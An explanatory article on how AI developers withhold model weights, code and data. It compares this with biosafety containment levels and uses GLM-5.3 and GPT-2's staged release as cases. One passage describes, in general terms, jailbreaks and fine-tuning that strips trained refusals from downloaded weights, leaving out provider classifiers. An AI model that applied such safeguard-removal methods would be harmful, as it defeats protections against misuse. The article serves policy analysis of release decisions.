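# Withholding AI Models and Code from Public Release, and the Comparison with Biosafety Containment

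## What can be withheld when an AI model is built?

A company that trains an artificial intelligence (AI) model may keep it for its own work, offer it to a few chosen customers, or let the public send it questions but not copy it. Developers restrict access partly to protect trade secrets, but since 2019 several have also held models back because they judged open release dangerous. In 2019, the American company OpenAI at first shared only the smaller versions of GPT-2, a model that writes text, because it thought they were less useful for misuse. In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model unexpectedly good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and withheld the downloadable files for two weeks.

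Biologists have worked with dangerous material for longer than AI researchers have, and their laboratories handle microbes under four increasingly strict levels of containment. *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) listed these biosafety rules among the practices that AI researchers might learn from, and the AI company Anthropic later named its "AI Safety Levels" after them. How good the comparison is depends partly on what a developer withholds, since a developer can publish some parts of an AI model without the others.

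### The parts of a release

A language model is a network of simple calculations whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, its weights. During training, a program repeatedly feeds text through the network and adjusts the weights to improve the network's predictions. *GLM-5.3*, the web page where anyone can now download Z.ai's model, gives its size as 753 billion weights. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. They can also alter it, most cheaply by fine-tuning, which means training it a little further on a small set of new examples.

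The other parts matter mostly because they add to what someone can do with the weights or reduce the need for them. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts all the parts into three overlapping groups: the model itself, material that helps outsiders analyse its risks, and material that helps them replicate it.

A research paper belongs to the replication group because it tells other specialists how the developer built the model. A team with enough money and computers can then try to build a similar one. Even a short announcement can point people towards a harmful idea they might not have had, such as using a cloned voice for telephone fraud. Ovadya and Whittlestone use the term "attention hazard" for research that does this.

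Training code allows more, since its recipient can repeat the training and change it, for instance by deleting the part that penalises unsafe behaviour. But the recipient has to pay for the training, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts. Releasing code without weights is common in smaller fields too. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of models trained on data such as satellite images, found that 39% of papers released no weights. About half of those, 19% of all the papers, did release their code, and a reader who wanted the model would have had to try to retrain it.

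The code that runs a model is a much smaller program that loads the weights and produces answers. In 2019, researchers at Microsoft published a chatbot, DialoGPT, but left out the last piece of code needed to generate text because the replies were often offensive or biased. This was a weak barrier. Shevlane (2022) points out in *Structured Access* that users either could not generate any text or found a substitute for the missing code online and gained full use of the model.

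Outsiders can use training data to look for biases or private information and to train their own models. Developers may withhold the data because of concerns about intellectual property, consent or privacy.

Safeguards are harder to place, because some are in the weights and others are separate programs around the model. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests, and this training carries over to every copy of the weights. The separate programs include classifiers, which are AI systems that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. If a developer publishes only the weights, a person who runs the model at home does so without the classifiers.

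The last thing a developer can withhold is access to the running model. A user with this access sends requests to the developer's computers and gets answers back, but does not receive any of the parts above.

### From fully closed to fully open

Solaiman arranged the possible combinations along a gradient of six levels, drawing on systems that developers had made known between 2018 and 2022.

| Level | What people outside the developer get | Example, as first released |
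|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement with selected samples | Gopher (DeepMind) |
| Staged release | The model in steps, with time between them to observe effects | GPT-2 (OpenAI) |
| Hosted access | A website or app in which to type requests | Midjourney |
| Access through an API | A connection through which their own software sends requests | GPT-3 (OpenAI) |
| Downloadable | The weights, without some of the other parts | OPT-175B (Meta) |
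| Fully open | Weights, code, data and documentation | GPT-J (EleutherAI) |

A model offered through an application programming interface (API) or a website runs on computers that the developer or a cloud company controls, so "hosted access" in the wider sense covers both. A developer can still use a "fully closed" model internally without telling anyone that it exists.

The gradient is a simplification, as Solaiman acknowledges. Staged release is a schedule, during which a model can pass through several of the other levels. A developer can also restrict any level short of fully open to selected partners. Such restrictions work better for hosted models, where the developer can cancel an account, than for downloads, which researchers can pass on to colleagues.

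Terminology is most confusing at the open end. Most downloadable models are released without their training code or data, so "open-weight" is a more accurate term for them than "open source", which many people use for any downloadable model. Specialists also disagree about which models count as fully open. Solaiman includes BLOOM, a language model from a research community of over 1,000 people, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts it one step lower because its licence forbids some uses. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) is a current example from the open end. Its developers released the weights together with the training and evaluation code, and every dataset they used is public.

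### Structured access

Shevlane thought the debate about what to publish left out an option. A model's weights are information that people can copy and inspect, but on the right computer they are also a tool. A developer can let people use the tool in certain ways without giving them the information, which Shevlane calls structured access.

The argument for it starts from a weakness of selective publication. A person can disclose some facts and keep others private, but know-how is different because people can use the same instructions for good or bad purposes. Users either know too little to use the technology at all or know enough to use it however they like. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT. GPT-2 also counts as selective disclosure on this view, because OpenAI chose which sizes to release but could not control a copy after releasing it.

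Structured access needs two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. They can be part of the software or take the form of rules and procedures. For example, a developer who does not want a language model to diagnose illnesses could remove medical text from its training data, or vet users and turn away those who want it for diagnosis. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from bypassing the use controls by altering the model or building their own version. Without them, the use controls would be largely ineffective, because a user could retrain the model.

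Shevlane's main example is GPT-3, which OpenAI offered through an API from 2020. OpenAI treated some uses as generally safe, such as extracting keywords from a passage, banned others, such as spam, and judged a middle group case by case. It could watch for violations, block offenders and change the rules later. One objection is that this lets a private company decide who may do what. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, and that releasing free copies would not distribute that power, because each user would be free to act but would have no say over how others use the technology.

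### The same model, hosted and downloaded

GLM-5.3 went through several levels of release in about two weeks, so it shows what changes between them. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) says that vetted security partners tested it in controlled settings, then Z.ai widened access through an API, and finally it released the weights. Tse and colleagues wrote the framework with Z.ai, so this account is partly the company's own. The weights have been public since 28 August, according to *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026), an article on the German site KIberblick.

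**Monitoring.** When someone uses GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's API, every request goes to a computer that Z.ai controls, so the company can look for patterns of abuse, limit the number of requests and close accounts. This reduces the user's privacy, since Z.ai may see confidential material. Nobody monitors use of the downloaded model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai conceded in its announcement that it would have no control over how people used or modified the model once the weights were public.

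**Removal of safeguards.** A user of a hosted model can try a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests so that the model answers as if it had no safeguards. If the jailbreak works, the provider can fix the fault for everyone at once. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which Tse and colleagues note can override its safeguards. Safeguards are much easier to remove from a downloaded copy. A few steps of fine-tuning are often enough to remove the trained refusals, and the download does not include the provider's classifiers. One competent team can also remove the safeguards and publish the result for people who lack the skill to do it themselves.

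If Z.ai found, a month after releasing GLM-5.3, that the model was more dangerous than its tests had shown, it could switch off the hosted version the same day. It could also take down the download page, but that would not remove the copies people had already downloaded. By then, the page showed 410,074 downloads in a month and listed 37 compressed versions and 3 fine-tuned ones.

Outside researchers can do more with a downloaded model than with a hosted one. Through a hosted service, they mostly see inputs and outputs, and they depend on the provider to keep the same version running. With the weights, they can study the model's internal calculations, repeat each other's experiments on an unchanged copy, and attack the model the way a real adversary would. Shevlane suggests that developers could narrow the gap by running researchers' analysis tools on the private model and sending back the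 results.

All of this assumes that the recipient can run the model. Cornelißen gives 217 gigabytes as the minimum for GLM-5.3 and calls the hardware hurdle brutal. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the processors alone for DeepSeek v3, an earlier Chinese open-weight model, would cost at least $256,000. Renting computers or using the compressed versions lowers the entry price, but a public file of this size is at first useful mainly to organisations and to people with money or skill.

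### Why publication is final

Every copy of a model's weights works as well as the original and runs without the developer. A platform such as Hugging Face, where developers post models for download, can delete its copy, which stops many casual users. Copies on private disks and other sites remain, and the developer cannot make their owners install a correction. A developer who withholds a model can therefore still release it later, but cannot undo a release. Ovadya and Whittlestone call the general pattern an "access ratchet".

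A leak has the same effect as a decision to publish. In 2022 Stability AI began a staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion by offering a hosted version, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, accounts for this irreversibility in a mathematical model of release decisions. Commey scores each policy by adding up its benefits minus its harms over time, then subtracting a one-time penalty for irreversible losses. In the baseline, this penalty is positive for open weights and zero for controlled access. Commey varies this assumption because an AI model under controlled access can also cause irreversible losses, for instance if intruders break into the provider's systems.

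Hosted access is far easier to end, since shutting off a server takes minutes. In 2022 Meta put a public demonstration of its science model Galactica online and withdrew it within three days, after users pointed out risks such as disinformation. Users keep what they have already obtained, though, and that can include enough of the model's answers to train an imitation, a technique known as distillation.

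### Dual use, and three reasons for holding back

Deciding what to withhold is difficult: developers often cannot separate dangerous models from useful ones because the same ability serves both ends. This is called dual use, a term familiar from biology. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) applies it to knowledge that can inform legitimate research but can also help someone cause harm. GLM-5.3's skill at finding security flaws is dual use because it can help a programmer repair a flaw or a criminal break in through it. Shevlane adds that AI is also dual use in another sense, because people can modify a system built only for good purposes to serve bad ones.

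One reason to withhold a model is therefore the fear that others would misuse it even though it works exactly as intended. That fear was Z.ai's reason for the two-week delay.

A developer may also worry about the model's own behaviour. The Microsoft researchers who released DialoGPT in an incomplete form were worried less about criminals than about the chance that the chatbot would insult a user who had asked it nothing improper.

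Commercial secrecy is another reason to withhold. A company that has paid for an expensive training run may not want competitors to have the weights, or the code and data that would help them catch up. Solaiman lists competition and intellectual property alongside misuse as reasons to withhold the material needed for replication, and a developer can have several of these reasons at once. OpenAI put GPT-3 behind an API partly for commercial reasons and partly because it feared that people would use open copies to mass-produce disinformation.

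## How do biosafety levels work?

The four biosafety levels (BSLs) run from BSL-1, for work with harmless microbes, to BSL-4, for work with viruses such as Ebola. *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, a manual by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), defines the levels used in the United States. The levels are for biosafety, the prevention of accidental infections and escapes. Preventing theft and deliberate misuse is a separate task called biosecurity.

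### The four levels

A biosafety level combines working practices, safety equipment and building features. Each level includes the precautions of the levels below it, so the table lists mainly what each one adds. The table draws on a CDC training lesson and a guide to the current manual, *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021), from ABSA International, an association of biosafety professionals.

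| Level | Typical microbe | Practices | Equipment | Building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | A harmless strain of *E. coli* | Hand-washing, no eating or drinking, care with needles, disinfection of surfaces and waste | Gloves; coats and eye protection as needed | An ordinary laboratory with open benches |
| BSL-2 | *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of skin infections | Limited access, a health programme for staff | A safety cabinet for tasks that may cause splashes or airborne droplets | An eyewash and an autoclave, which sterilises waste with steam |
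| BSL-3 | *Mycobacterium tuberculosis* | Controlled access; live samples leave only inside two containers | A safety cabinet for all work with infectious material; respirators as needed | Two self-closing doors in a row, inward airflow, a hands-free sink |
| BSL-4 | Ebola and Marburg viruses | A change of clothes on entry, a shower on exit, daily checks of vital systems | A sealed cabinet, or a full-body suit with its own air supply | Airlocks, a sealed inner shell, separate ventilation |

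BSL-2 adds protection mainly against splashes, cuts and droplets. Its main equipment is the biosafety cabinet, a ventilated workbench with a partly open front. Air flows in past the worker's hands, keeping droplets from a shaken or opened tube away from the worker's face, and leaves through a fine filter. CDC and NIH's *BMBL 6 Appendix A* describes cabinets as only one part of a safety programme that also needs good practices and a suitable building.

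At BSL-3 the microbes can cause serious or deadly disease when inhaled, so the building has to control the air too. The ventilation draws air from the corridor into the laboratory, so if someone drops a tube outside the cabinet, the contaminated air tends to stay in the room.

BSL-4 is for microbes that often kill and usually have no vaccine or treatment, and for related microbes whose risk is still unknown. Some BSL-4 laboratories keep the microbe in a gas-tight cabinet, and workers handle it through attached gloves. In others, the worker wears a suit with higher air pressure inside than outside, so air flows out through a tear, not in. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* reports 38 BSL-4 laboratories worldwide in 2010 and 2011, when there were several thousand BSL-3 laboratories.

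### How a laboratory chooses a level

Researchers choose a biosafety level for each piece of work, starting from the microbe's risk group, so a microbe has no fixed level. Tulane University's *Classification of Human Etiologic Agents on the Basis of Hazard* reproduces the NIH definitions of the risk groups. Microbes in Risk Group 1 do not cause disease in healthy adults. Those in Risk Group 2 cause disease that is rarely serious and often treatable. Those in Risk Group 3 cause serious or lethal disease for which a vaccine or treatment may exist, while those in Risk Group 4 cause serious or lethal disease for which there is usually neither.

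Risk groups and biosafety levels are easy to confuse because there are four of each. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), which contains a draft of new biosafety rules, calls them "related but not equivalent". The risk group describes the microbe, while the level describes how a laboratory handles it. Work with a Risk Group 3 microbe often takes place at BSL-3, but a risk assessment can call for a higher or lower level.

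One reason is the route of infection. HIV is in Risk Group 3 because it causes a lethal disease, but hospitals routinely test blood for it at BSL-2 because it does not spread through the air. The tuberculosis bacterium, also in Risk Group 3, spreads through the air, so growing it calls for BSL-3.

Whether a treatment is available also affects a pathogen's biosafety level, but having one does not automatically lower it. American regulators approved a vaccine against the most common species of Ebola virus in 2019, and laboratories still handle that virus at BSL-4.

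The level for a given microbe can depend on the planned procedure. *Burkholderia pseudomallei*, a soil bacterium, causes a severe disease called melioidosis. According to ABSA International, the manual recommends BSL-2 for the first step of testing a patient's sample, when a technician puts some of it in a dish to see what grows. It recommends BSL-3 for most other handling of contaminated samples. Needles, animals and large volumes also add risk, because they give a microbe more ways to reach a person.

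Genetic changes complicate the choice further. Under the draft rules, researchers start with the original microbe's risk and assess how the change affects that risk. Deleting a gene that a virus needs to multiply may justify a lower level. If researchers combine genes from several microbes, they must first assume that every gene works as it did in its original host, then consider whether the combination is more dangerous than any of the source microbes. Experiments that put genes from the 1918 pandemic influenza virus into another influenza virus require BSL-3 with extra precautions.

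The manual divides the assessment into six steps. Researchers identify the hazards of the microbe, then those of the procedures, and then choose a level and any additional safeguards. A biosafety professional or committee reviews the choice before the work starts. The laboratory then checks its staff's skills, because a safety cabinet gives less protection to someone who is untrained or careless, and the condition of its equipment. It repeats the whole assessment regularly.

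Biosafety levels work best for microbes that people have studied for decades. When there is too little information to judge the risk clearly, CDC and NIH advise considering additional safeguards until more data are available. The draft NIH rules are stricter about new microbes. If the manual gives a microbe neither a risk group nor a biosafety level, the local safety committee cannot approve the work until NIH has set a level. This would also apply to organisms that scientists design with the help of AI.

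### From Fort Detrick to the 1984 manual

Many of the precautions are older than the levels. In 1943 the US Army opened a biological weapons laboratory at Camp Detrick, later Fort Detrick, in Maryland. Its staff handled dangerous bacteria in large quantities and often became infected. The laboratory's safety department, which Arnold Wedum led for many years, investigated how they were infected and developed cabinets, ventilation systems and working rules that other laboratories later copied.

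The cabinets alone seem to have reduced infections less than one might expect. *Laboratory-acquired Infections Beyond Bioterrorism* describes a 2004 study by Rusnak and colleagues of infections at Fort Detrick from 1943 to 1989. Infection rates did not fall appreciably after the laboratory introduced cabinets in 1949. They fell later, when workers received effective vaccines, among other changes. Fort Detrick was unusual, so cabinets may still be useful elsewhere, but the study is a reason not to credit equipment with the whole effect of a safety programme.

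The idea of matching levels of containment to levels of risk spread in the 1970s because of genetic engineering. Biologists had learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, had planned to modify *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, with DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents. Colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might infect people and spread. In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to voluntarily postpone certain experiments, including those that would give bacteria genes from tumour viruses or new antibiotic resistance.

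The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. About 140 people attended, most of them scientists. They agreed that most of the work could resume if containment was as strict as the estimated risk required, and that researchers should not yet do some of the most dangerous experiments. They also recommended a second kind of barrier, biological containment, which means using bacteria so weakened that they are unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.

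In 1976, NIH turned these recommendations into guidelines that set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three of biological containment. Experiments using DNA from more worrying sources needed a stricter laboratory, a weaker host bacterium, or both. These assignments were largely guesses, since nobody had seen a genetically engineered microbe cause an illness or knew how likely one was to do so.

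The evidence that followed was mostly reassuring. The laboratory strain of *E. coli* colonised the human gut poorly. To test the feared scenario, NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse virus into a weakened strain and gave the live bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments with the standard laboratory strain or allowed them at the lowest level. It could do this fairly quickly because it had the power to revise its own guidelines, and Congress had not passed any of the bills that would have made them law.

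Meanwhile, the CDC had been grouping disease-causing microbes by hazard. In 1984, the CDC and NIH combined the two lines of work in the first edition of their manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, which set out biosafety levels 1 to 4 for infectious microbes in general. The fifth edition (2007) describes the manual as the "code of practice" for the field.

### Who enforces the rules

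The manual has no legal force of its own. Its editors stress in the foreword that it is advisory, but acknowledge that some people use it as a regulation. *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (Kuiken, 2024), a report for the US Congress, describes the manual as one of several overlapping instruments, alongside the NIH guidelines and the law on dangerous microbes and toxins.

Under the NIH guidelines, an institution that receives NIH support and works with genetically engineered material must set up a biosafety committee, which reviews experiments and the biosafety level proposed for each. Committees have at least five members, and at least two of them must have no other connection to the institution. Researchers may not take part in approving their own projects. If an institution breaks the rules, NIH can attach conditions to its grants or end them.

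This arrangement has three weaknesses. Most committee members usually work for the institution whose research they judge. A private company that takes no NIH money can ignore the guidelines, although NIH encourages such companies to follow them. Even at a university that receives NIH money, the current guidelines do not cover research on microbes that nobody has genetically altered.

In August 2026, NIH proposed replacing the guidelines with a broader policy and took public comments until 19 October. An NIH table (2026) lists the proposed changes.

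| Subject | Current guidelines | Draft policy |
|---|---|---|
| Research covered | Work with genetically engineered material | Laboratory work with natural or altered microbes and other biological hazards to human health |
| Lowering a containment level | Needs NIH approval in every case | Local committee decides for Risk Group 2; NIH decides on first requests for Groups 3 and 4 |
| Low-risk experiments | The full committee reviews them | One member or a small group may approve some of them |
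| Reports of accidents | Available on request under freedom of information law | Institutions must post them on a public website |

The public has had more access since June 2025, when institutions became required to post the approved minutes of their committee meetings (University of Maine, *Biosafety*, 2025). In July 2026, the White House also restricted two categories of high-risk research. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes the policy as focusing on an experiment's possible consequences rather than on a short list of microbes.

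Binding law applies to a list of "select agents", microbes and toxins that could severely threaten public health or agriculture. The list includes the microbes that cause anthrax and smallpox, and the poison ricin. The rules concern biosecurity as much as biosafety. Any organisation that wants to possess these agents, including a private company, must register with the government, and every person with access must pass a check by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). The organisation needs permission to move a sample to another laboratory and must immediately report any theft, loss or release.

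The Federal Select Agent Program runs this system. Its annual report for 2024 says that 230 organisations had registered and 8,902 people had approval by the end of that year. The programme carried out 196 inspections and barred 18 people. Inspectors can suspend or revoke a registration, and violations can lead to fines or criminal investigations. In 2024 the programme did not suspend or revoke any registrations, but it notified the FBI of 14 matters for possible investigation.

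### Laboratory infections and escapes

Laboratory workers in the early twentieth century routinely sucked liquids into glass tubes by mouth. In a 1941 review of 50 laboratory typhoid infections, Kisskalt and Phillips found the route of infection for 23 and traced 16 of those to this practice. The practice has largely disappeared, but human error is still the main known cause of laboratory infections.

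*Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) is the broadest recent count. It draws on journals, databases and online reports, and lists 309 infections, eight of them fatal. It attributes 69% of the infections to procedural errors, such as poor technique or the wrong protective equipment. It also lists 16 escapes, including three each of anthrax bacteria, poliovirus and the SARS virus.

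Most of the infections (81%) involved fairly ordinary microbes in Risk Group 2. Risk Group 4 accounted for 1%, or three people, including a Russian scientist who died in 2004 after pricking herself with a needle containing Ebola virus. Risk Group 4's share is small partly because few laboratories handle such microbes, so it does not measure how well BSL-4 works.

A single outbreak made up more than a third of the total. *Salmonella* from teaching and clinical laboratories infected 109 people in 38 American states. Some were children who had never been in a laboratory but lived with someone who worked or studied in one. The bacteria probably travelled home on hands, clothes or belongings, which can happen without any breach of a high-security building.

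Containment can fail at the upper biosafety levels too. After the 2003 SARS epidemic ended, laboratory workers caught the virus in 2003 and 2004. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* lists one case from a BSL-3 laboratory in Singapore, one from a BSL-4 laboratory in Taiwan and four from a single BSL-3 laboratory in China. The infection spread beyond the laboratory in Beijing, and the mother of one infected researcher died. Health workers stopped that outbreak with ordinary public health measures, finding and isolating contacts.

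A third case concerns a judgement about the microbe itself. In 2009 a geneticist at the University of Chicago died of plague after working with a strain that scientists considered too weak to cause disease in people. The strain had trouble obtaining iron, but the geneticist had an undiagnosed condition that causes the body to store too much of it, which probably gave the bacteria the iron they needed. Risk groups assume that the person exposed is a healthy adult, and the geneticist's condition made that assumption wrong.

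Official totals can leave out deaths like the one in Chicago. The Federal Select Agent Program reports no deaths among workers from select agents in regulated laboratories since it began in 2003, and no known illnesses among the general public. But Blacksell and colleagues count two American deaths from plague bacteria, which are on the select agent list. The programme did not count the Chicago death because the rules exempted the weakened strain.

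Laboratory accidents do happen, but how often is much less certain. American laboratories reported 639 releases of select agents to the CDC between 2004 and 2010. "Release" here broadly covers any exposure of a worker, and only 11 of the reports involved an infection. None of the 11 people died or infected anyone else. About 10,600 people had approved access in 2010, so the rate was very roughly one or two infections a year per 10,000 people. Some of them may have seldom handled the agents, which would make the rate for active workers higher.

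Canada has unusually good data because it requires licensed laboratories to report incidents. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2022* (Abalos, Gauthier and colleagues, 2023) reports 40 confirmed exposure incidents in 2022, or 3.8 per 100 active licences. Two of the incidents led to suspected infections.

Elsewhere, researchers mostly rely on what laboratories choose to publish. The United States accounts for 238 of the 309 infections that Blacksell and colleagues found, probably more because of differences in reporting than because of the laboratories themselves. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, an attempt to catalogue serious incidents, notes that none of the earlier lists is complete. Without a count of all accidents and of the hours people spend at each level, nobody can calculate how much safer each level is than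 the one below it. Byers and Harding, in *Laboratory-Associated Infections*, argue that systematic reporting would help laboratories base their precautions on evidence.

The NIH draft includes a national centre to collect such data. Institutions could send it confidential reports of near-misses, and NIH would not use the reports to punish an institution or cut its funding unless the incident had caused an infection or a release into the environment.

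## What did the first withheld AI models show?

When OpenAI finished GPT-2 in early 2019, AI researchers had nothing like biosafety levels or local safety committees, and most of them routinely published their models. OpenAI had to invent a release procedure as it went along, and it explained its reasons at each step. Two students soon showed that outsiders could easily get around the procedure.

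### GPT-2, February to November 2019

GPT-2 predicts the next word of a text, and can repeat this to continue an opening sentence for several paragraphs. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages. The largest version has 1.5 billion weights, roughly a five-hundredth the size of GLM-5.3. *Better language models and their implications*, OpenAI's announcement of 14 February 2019, says that the model wrote reasonable text about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit and could do badly on technical ones. The model also sometimes described fires burning under water.

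OpenAI feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or mass-produce abuse and spam. It published a research paper, a much smaller version of the model, and the code for generating text with it. It withheld the full model's weights, the training data, and the training code. The company expected that some researchers could reproduce the work anyway, but it wanted to limit how many groups did so at first and give everyone else time to discuss the consequences. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

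In May, OpenAI adopted a plan of staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time.

| Month in 2019 | Weights in the version released | Share of full size | Published with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Research paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample texts from all four sizes, part of the training data |
| August | 774 million | 50% | Technical report, model agreement for sharing with partners |
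| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

At each step OpenAI considered marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already cause without it. It judged the May version riskier than the February one but released it, partly because many other groups could already train something similar.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a long 2021 report from Stanford University, says the delay is meant to allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. It also warns that outside testers who depend on the developer for early access may hesitate to publish unflattering results, so it suggests that a neutral board choose the testers.

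OpenAI chose four research organisations to receive the full model. They studied how believable the model's text was, how extremists might use it, what biases it had and how well software could detect its output. OpenAI described the arrangement in its technical report on the release, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019).

Researchers at Cornell University showed people hand-picked news articles written by GPT-2. In one group, 72% judged them credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. OpenAI said in August that results like this made it more cautious. In a Cornell survey three months later, readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the half-size version and 6.07 for the May version. OpenAI took the small increase over the half-size version as a reason to release the full model. The weakness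 of this reasoning is that several small increases can add up to a large one, even if each looks harmless compared with the one before.

The other results were less reassuring. A centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on texts from four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism, and the resulting model wrote propaganda for each. OpenAI's own detection program recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI had said in August that a working detector would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 comments on a website are machine-written, and that a detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds of text. It would catch 95 machine-written comments and wrongly flag 495 human-written ones. At 99.9%, it would catch nearly all the machine-written comments and wrongly flag about ten human-written ones.

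OpenAI also looked for actual misuse. It found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing (tricking people into revealing passwords), but no sign that anyone had written the software or carried out the idea. This is weak evidence of safety because OpenAI could not monitor the public versions.

OpenAI released GPT-2's full weights in November. It had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and it wanted to help researchers working on detection and give later developers an example of a completed staged release. By then, withholding the model also offered less protection. OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and other developers had released larger language models.

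### Two students build a copy

In late August 2019, more than two months before OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, two master's students at Brown University published the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter replication. Neither had worked on language models before. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues describe how they did it in *OpenGPT-2*.

The students started from the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and changed it to match OpenAI's description of GPT-2. Most of Grover's settings worked without adjustment. OpenAI had withheld its training data but had said that it collected pages from links that users of the discussion site Reddit had rated well. The students did the same, removed duplicates and non-English text, and trained the model on the rest. They estimated that the computing, which Google provided through a research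 programme, would cost about $50,000 to rent. On most tests, their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI had reported for GPT-2.

Gokaslan and colleagues argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being difficult to copy, and that they had proved it was not by replicating it despite their inexperience. They also thought that publishing would help defenders, because language models were then the best tools for detecting text written by other language models. Their replication suggests that withholding weights delays capable outsiders only until they find the money and follow the paper, which took about six months for GPT-2.

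OpenAI never released the dataset or the training code. The students published their substitute dataset as OpenWebText, and by February 2023 people were downloading it about 1.2 million times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023). Gokaslan attributes its success to OpenAI's refusal to publish the original. Facebook used OpenWebText in developing its RoBERTa model, and OpenAI then built its GPT-2 detector on RoBERTa, so OpenAI itself benefited from the students' substitute.

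Replication also became much cheaper. In his newsletter in 2024, Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019 and later a co-founder of Anthropic, put the cost of training GPT-2 at $100,000 in 2019 and no more than $500 five years later. The first figure was double the usual estimate, to be safe. Willison (2024) reported that the smallest GPT-2 could by then be trained in 90 minutes on rented computers for $20. The expense of training therefore protects a withheld model less each year.

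### Hype or useful practice?

Most academic researchers who commented in February 2019 disliked OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, summed up their complaints that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to keep it except to generate publicity. In the Twitter reactions collected by Packt Hub, Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing reproducible science. Mark Riedl, another AI researcher, thought the work was good but that withholding the model inflated its reputation while preventing anyone from checking it.

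OpenAI made this worse by briefing selected journalists before the model's announcement, on condition that they publish nothing until 14 February. Many articles describing an AI too dangerous to release therefore appeared on the same day. The Next Web suggested a duller headline, that OpenAI had improved a text generator. OpenAI gained attention, but a wish for publicity does not explain why it then spent nine months studying misuse and published most of the results.

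Hugh Zhang, a researcher at Stanford, made a more careful case against withholding in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (The Gradient, 2019). He distinguished destructive technologies, such as engineered viruses, from deceptive ones, such as faked photographs. He argued that society has to restrict access to a sufficiently destructive technology, because knowing about a virus does not protect anyone from it. But a deceptive technology loses much of its power once people know what it can do. In his view, Photoshop did little damage because everyone learned that photographs could be fake, and openly releasing text generators would teach people the same lesson about text. Zhang also feared that other laboratories would copy OpenAI and end the sharing that had let researchers build quickly on each other's work and check surprising results.

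The weak point in this argument is that some harms do not depend on fooling an informed reader. Spam, for example, can bury real messages even if nobody believes it. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply also published in The Gradient, objected that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so much on social media. The two sides disagreed less than their titles suggest, since Zhang accepted a short delay for especially dangerous deceptive technologies and asked OpenAI to name a date for the full release.

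Defenders of OpenAI thought developers should practise withholding a fairly harmless model before someone built a dangerous one. Most did not argue that GPT-2 itself was very dangerous. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 had pointed to biotechnology and computer security as fields with long experience of decisions about withholding work. That summer, Ovadya and Whittlestone proposed borrowing from biosafety.

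This reasoning persuaded Connor Leahy, a student who had trained a weaker replication of GPT-2. Leahy had planned to publish the weights but decided not to after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere, whom he thanked in *Addendum* for their help with the decision. Several organisations also held back their larger models, so a voluntary norm had some effect for a few months. The team behind Grover withheld its larger model at first, and AI21 Labs released only a version equal in size to the public versions of GPT-2 and Grover.

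Clark later suspected that the policy had also encouraged people to replicate the model, because they saw OpenAI break with a norm and wanted to prove it wrong. There may have been more replications than if OpenAI had published the model. This is a guess, but the full title of the students' article, which ends "Because You Can Too", is consistent with it.

Clark's review of the predictions is more solid. Everything on OpenAI's list of misuses happened, but mostly years later, with much better models, and with less serious effects than the company had expected. The most disruptive use, filling the internet with low-quality text to earn money, was not on the list. OpenAI had imagined a skilled and well-funded opponent, but misuse grew when simple websites let unskilled people use the technology. Clark also regretted that, apart from the study of fake news articles, the company had run too few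 experiments to support its warnings.

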